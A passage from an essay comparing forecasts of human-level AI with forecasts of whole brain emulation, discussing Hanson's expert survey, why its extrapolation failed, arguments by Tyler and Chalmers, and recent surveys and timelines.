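| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Less than 1% | More than 2,000 years |
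| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 400 years |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 200 years |
| Language | Henry Kautz | 10% | 200 years |
| Language | Claire Cardie | 20% | 100 years |
| Constraint satisfaction, such as timetabling | Boi Faltings | Already past human level at the start | None |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolated all of the answers from Hanson's respondents and got a median of 372 years from 2020. The same calculation for 107 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 36 years. Experience accounts for some of the difference. Answers from researchers with at least 20 years in their subfield, like Hanson's respondents, gave 142 years, though there were only eight of them, while answers from those with less than ten years gave 24. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have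 been recent, or that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

### Why the extrapolation failed

At the rates Kautz and Cardie gave, language would now be between 15% and 33% of the way to human level. Current systems can converse about almost anything and write proofs that mathematicians had failed to find, so they are surely further along than that.

Hanson can't exempt language models from his forecast, because his term "usual AI" covered hand-coded algorithms, including statistical ones. A language model's learning algorithm is hand-coded, though its weights are not, and the people he first questioned worked on statistical methods.

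One possible explanation is that the experts measured progress on the wrong scale. A saver whose money grows by 10% a year takes 24 years to get from 1% of a target to 10% of it. At that apparent rate the remaining 90% would take 240 years, but it actually takes another 24. AI research had inputs that grew in this way. Computation was getting about ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, so 372 more years of business as usual would make it

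10^(372 ÷ 7.7) ≈ 10⁴⁸

times cheaper. A budget that bought 10²³ FLOP in 2020, roughly enough to train GPT-3, would then buy 10⁷¹. That is 10³⁰ times Cotra's estimate for the whole of animal evolution, and far more than physics allows anyone to compute on Earth.

Hanson has suggested that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms by letting researchers try more ideas, so it would be hard for him to argue that computing power was never what held AI back. He did expect hardware to improve more slowly than before, which would lengthen the timetable. But companies spent far more on hardware, and algorithms improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

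The other explanation is that the method changed. Hanson's survey treated each subfield as progressing separately, with its own experts and techniques. Neural networks then became the main method in vision, speech, translation and many other subfields within a few years, so an advance in one often carried over to the others. The timing of the answers fits this explanation. In 2012, Hanson, his colleagues, Mitchell and Shanahan all saw no acceleration. In 2015 and 2016, three experts in data analysis, language and robotics reported that progress had sped up in the previous two to five years, though one in constraint reasoning thought it had slowed.

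The two explanations work together, since neural networks were the method that could turn cheaper computation into ability across many fields. The experts may well have been right about the previous 20 years, but a survey about the past could hardly have shown that the next 20 would be different.

### Hanson's defence

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson gave a further reason to expect a long wait. Innovation consists mostly of small improvements, with a few larger ones. Even the most-cited papers in a field receive a fairly small share of its citations. If AI advances in the same way and is still far from human level, no single discovery will suddenly close the gap. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was an unusually large step, but not that it was out of line with the previous 70 years of computing.

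This is a good argument against a sudden breakthrough, but a long series of small improvements can still be fast. Much of the progress since 2019 has come from larger training runs and steady efficiency gains. That is roughly the pattern Hanson described, but at a pace he did not expect.

Hanson gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, at a time when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. Impressive demonstrations had drawn him from physics to AI in 1983, and he had seen similar excitement every decade since. He preferred to track how much the economy pays for AI compared with human workers. This is a sensible check on demonstrations, though spending will lag behind ability if firms are slow to adopt new tools. He still thought emulation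 "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

Hanson's bet remains open, but progress in emulation has done little to support it. He advises Eon Systems, whose virtual fly caused a stir in March 2026. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he reposted a complaint from another adviser, Kenneth Hayworth, who had urged the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence.

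### Whether a well-defined goal helps

Sandberg and Bostrom had a different reason to take emulation seriously. In their 2008 roadmap, they argued that emulation has a well-defined goal, which people might reach by extending existing technology. A planner can work out, for example, how many microscopes it takes to scan a brain. They argued that AI researchers, by contrast, had no clear measure of how far they were from success, and at the time nobody could have listed what it would take to build a machine that reasons.

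But a clear goal does not make the remaining work easy to estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed for a human emulation differ by a factor of 10²⁵, depending on how much detail the copy needs. Clear milestones can also be misleading. Anyone who measured progress on the worm by the share of neurons mapped would have thought the job nearly done in 1986, but no worm model has yet passed a demanding test of emulation.

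AI research turned out not to need to measure how far it was from its goal, because a search only requires a way to determine which of two candidates is better. AlphaGo Zero's designers could compare each new network with the last by playing 400 games, without knowing how strong a Go player could possibly be.

AI progress is still hard to forecast because there is no agreed measure of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people. According to the report, leading tests often become too easy within two years of release. A rising score therefore shows that systems are improving, but not how much is left to do.

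### Why engineers might get there first

In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler predicted that other kinds of machine intelligence would arrive well before emulation became feasible. His main argument is that engineers rarely copy living things in detail. Birds showed that flight was possible, but engineers did not scan them to build aeroplanes. Nor did they scan kidneys to make water filters or beaver dams to build the Hoover Dam.

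Tyler chose examples that suit his argument. Fruit growers copy a good apple tree by grafting a cutting, and drug makers still grow mould to produce penicillin, but in both cases the organism does the copying. A cutting grows into a tree by itself, whereas a scanned brain does nothing until someone supplies the update rules, so emulation is more like building an aeroplane from photographs of a bird.

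He also questions the comparison with moving a program to a new computer. People write an emulator because it is much simpler than the software it will run. He argues that most of a brain's complexity is in its small parts and in the environment that shaped them, so the emulator would be the hard part. The neuropeptides and ion channels missing from the worm and fly models support his argument.

His economic argument has held up best. A half-finished AI can filter spam or translate a menu, but a half-finished emulation can't do half of a person's job, so it earns nothing to fund the rest of its development. Tyler says emulation has no applications because it is "a technology which doesn't work". He expected the money to come from organisations such as search-engine companies, which would want something far larger than one human-sized mind, and he pointed out that a system whose training data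 is on the internet can learn very quickly. Both points describe the rise of language models well. He was less accurate in expecting the first powerful systems not to compete with people, since language models do work that people are paid for, such as writing prose and code.

Emulation research has some useful by-products, including better microscopes and maps for neuroscientists, but they have not attracted comparable investment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation.

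Chalmers's idea of an "extendible" method helps explain why investors kept funding AI after the first useful products. A method is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having a child produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce a genius. Emulation has the same limitation, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible because developers can change the algorithm, add data or train for longer.

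Chalmers was asking how AI might go beyond human level, not which kind would come first, and a method that can't be extended could still reach human level first. But extendibility also matters below that level. A developer with a mediocre language model can improve it and sell the next version, while a team that has perfectly emulated a worm still has to start again to emulate a fly.

### What forecasters expect now

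The 2025 survey by Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, comes closest to asking which route will win. They asked 67 researchers and forecasters what the first "digital mind" would be, meaning a computer system with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median probabilities were 50% for a machine-learning system, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for something else and 20% for none ever. (Medians need not add up to 100%.)

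Emulation has a stronger case as a route to consciousness than as a route to intelligence. The same participants gave brain simulations an 88% chance of being capable of experience in principle, compared with 70% for machine learning. They still expected machine learning to produce consciousness first, citing its investment and momentum and the disappointing record of projects such as the Human Brain Project. They would presumably have favored machine learning more strongly if the question had been about intelligence alone. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

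Forecasts for AI in general disagree far more about dates:

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Markram | 2009 | Detailed artificial human brain | By 2019 |
| Hanson | Early 2020s | Human-level AI | 2150 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
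| Schons | 2026 | Human brain emulation | Late 2040s |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI too valuable to a leading developer for it to go back to human programmers | Mid-2028 |
| Caviola and Saad's participants | 2025 | Digital minds reach a 50% chance of existing | 2050 |

Markram's date has passed without success. Kurzweil's is three years away. He expected much of the necessary software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but reverse-engineering has contributed little to today's leading systems.

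The researchers' forecasts come from large surveys that Sarma and colleagues summarise. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year, but it was still 69 years earlier than the median for full automation. Part of this gap is reasonable, because firms take time to adopt machines and may keep people for other reasons. Hanson noticed a similar gap in earlier surveys and took it as a reason to distrust forecasts of 40 or 50 years. The gap is a reason to distrust the answers, but it doesn't show that the later date is more accurate.

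Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast is much earlier, but it is for a narrower event, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Caviola and Saad's participants gave median estimates of a 20% chance that someone will have created a digital mind by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. 89% thought a digital mind was unlikely to arrive before AI that can match people at almost all economically valuable tasks, which suggests they expected such AI first.

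The AI researchers' date of 2047 and Schons's date of the late 2040s for a human emulation are close but not comparable. Schons described what a well-funded programme might achieve if its main technical problems are solved, whereas the researchers were forecasting what will happen. The researchers were also asked about a harder test, outperforming people at every task. An emulation of one competent person would match human ability without doing that.

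### When each route speeds up the other

Hanson once considered what emulations would do for ordinary AI. Suppose that AI needs another three centuries and emulations arrive halfway. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so the remaining 150 years of progress correspond to ten doublings. If an economy of emulated workers doubled every month, ordinary AI would follow in ten months. (Workers who run much faster than people could still live through centuries of subjective time in those months, which is why Hanson thought their era worth a book.)

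AI can also speed up emulation, as several of Caviola and Saad's participants expected. To some extent it already has, by taking over much of the work of tracing neurons. More capable systems could also take over the costly proofreading, design experiments and look for the rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour.

Other steps depend on chemistry and equipment. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature before researchers can measure how their synapses change. Fixing, staining and expanding tissue takes weeks. If 30,000 electron microscopes would need ten years to scan a human brain, as estimated, scanning it in one year would require 300,000, at a cost of at least $150 billion. Expansion microscopy may need far fewer microscopes, but a careful team would still want to scan and emulate a mouse brain first, because scanning destroys the brain and a missed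 measurement can't be made later. Even with AI that could do all the intellectual work, a human emulation would probably take a year or more.

AI could therefore speed up emulation greatly without making it arrive first. For emulation to win, AI would have to become good enough to solve the biology and then stall short of general intelligence, or governments would have to stop AI development while allowing brain research to continue. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey raised both possibilities. Both are conceivable, but a system that could work out how 86 billion neurons behave would already be doing some of the hardest science there is.
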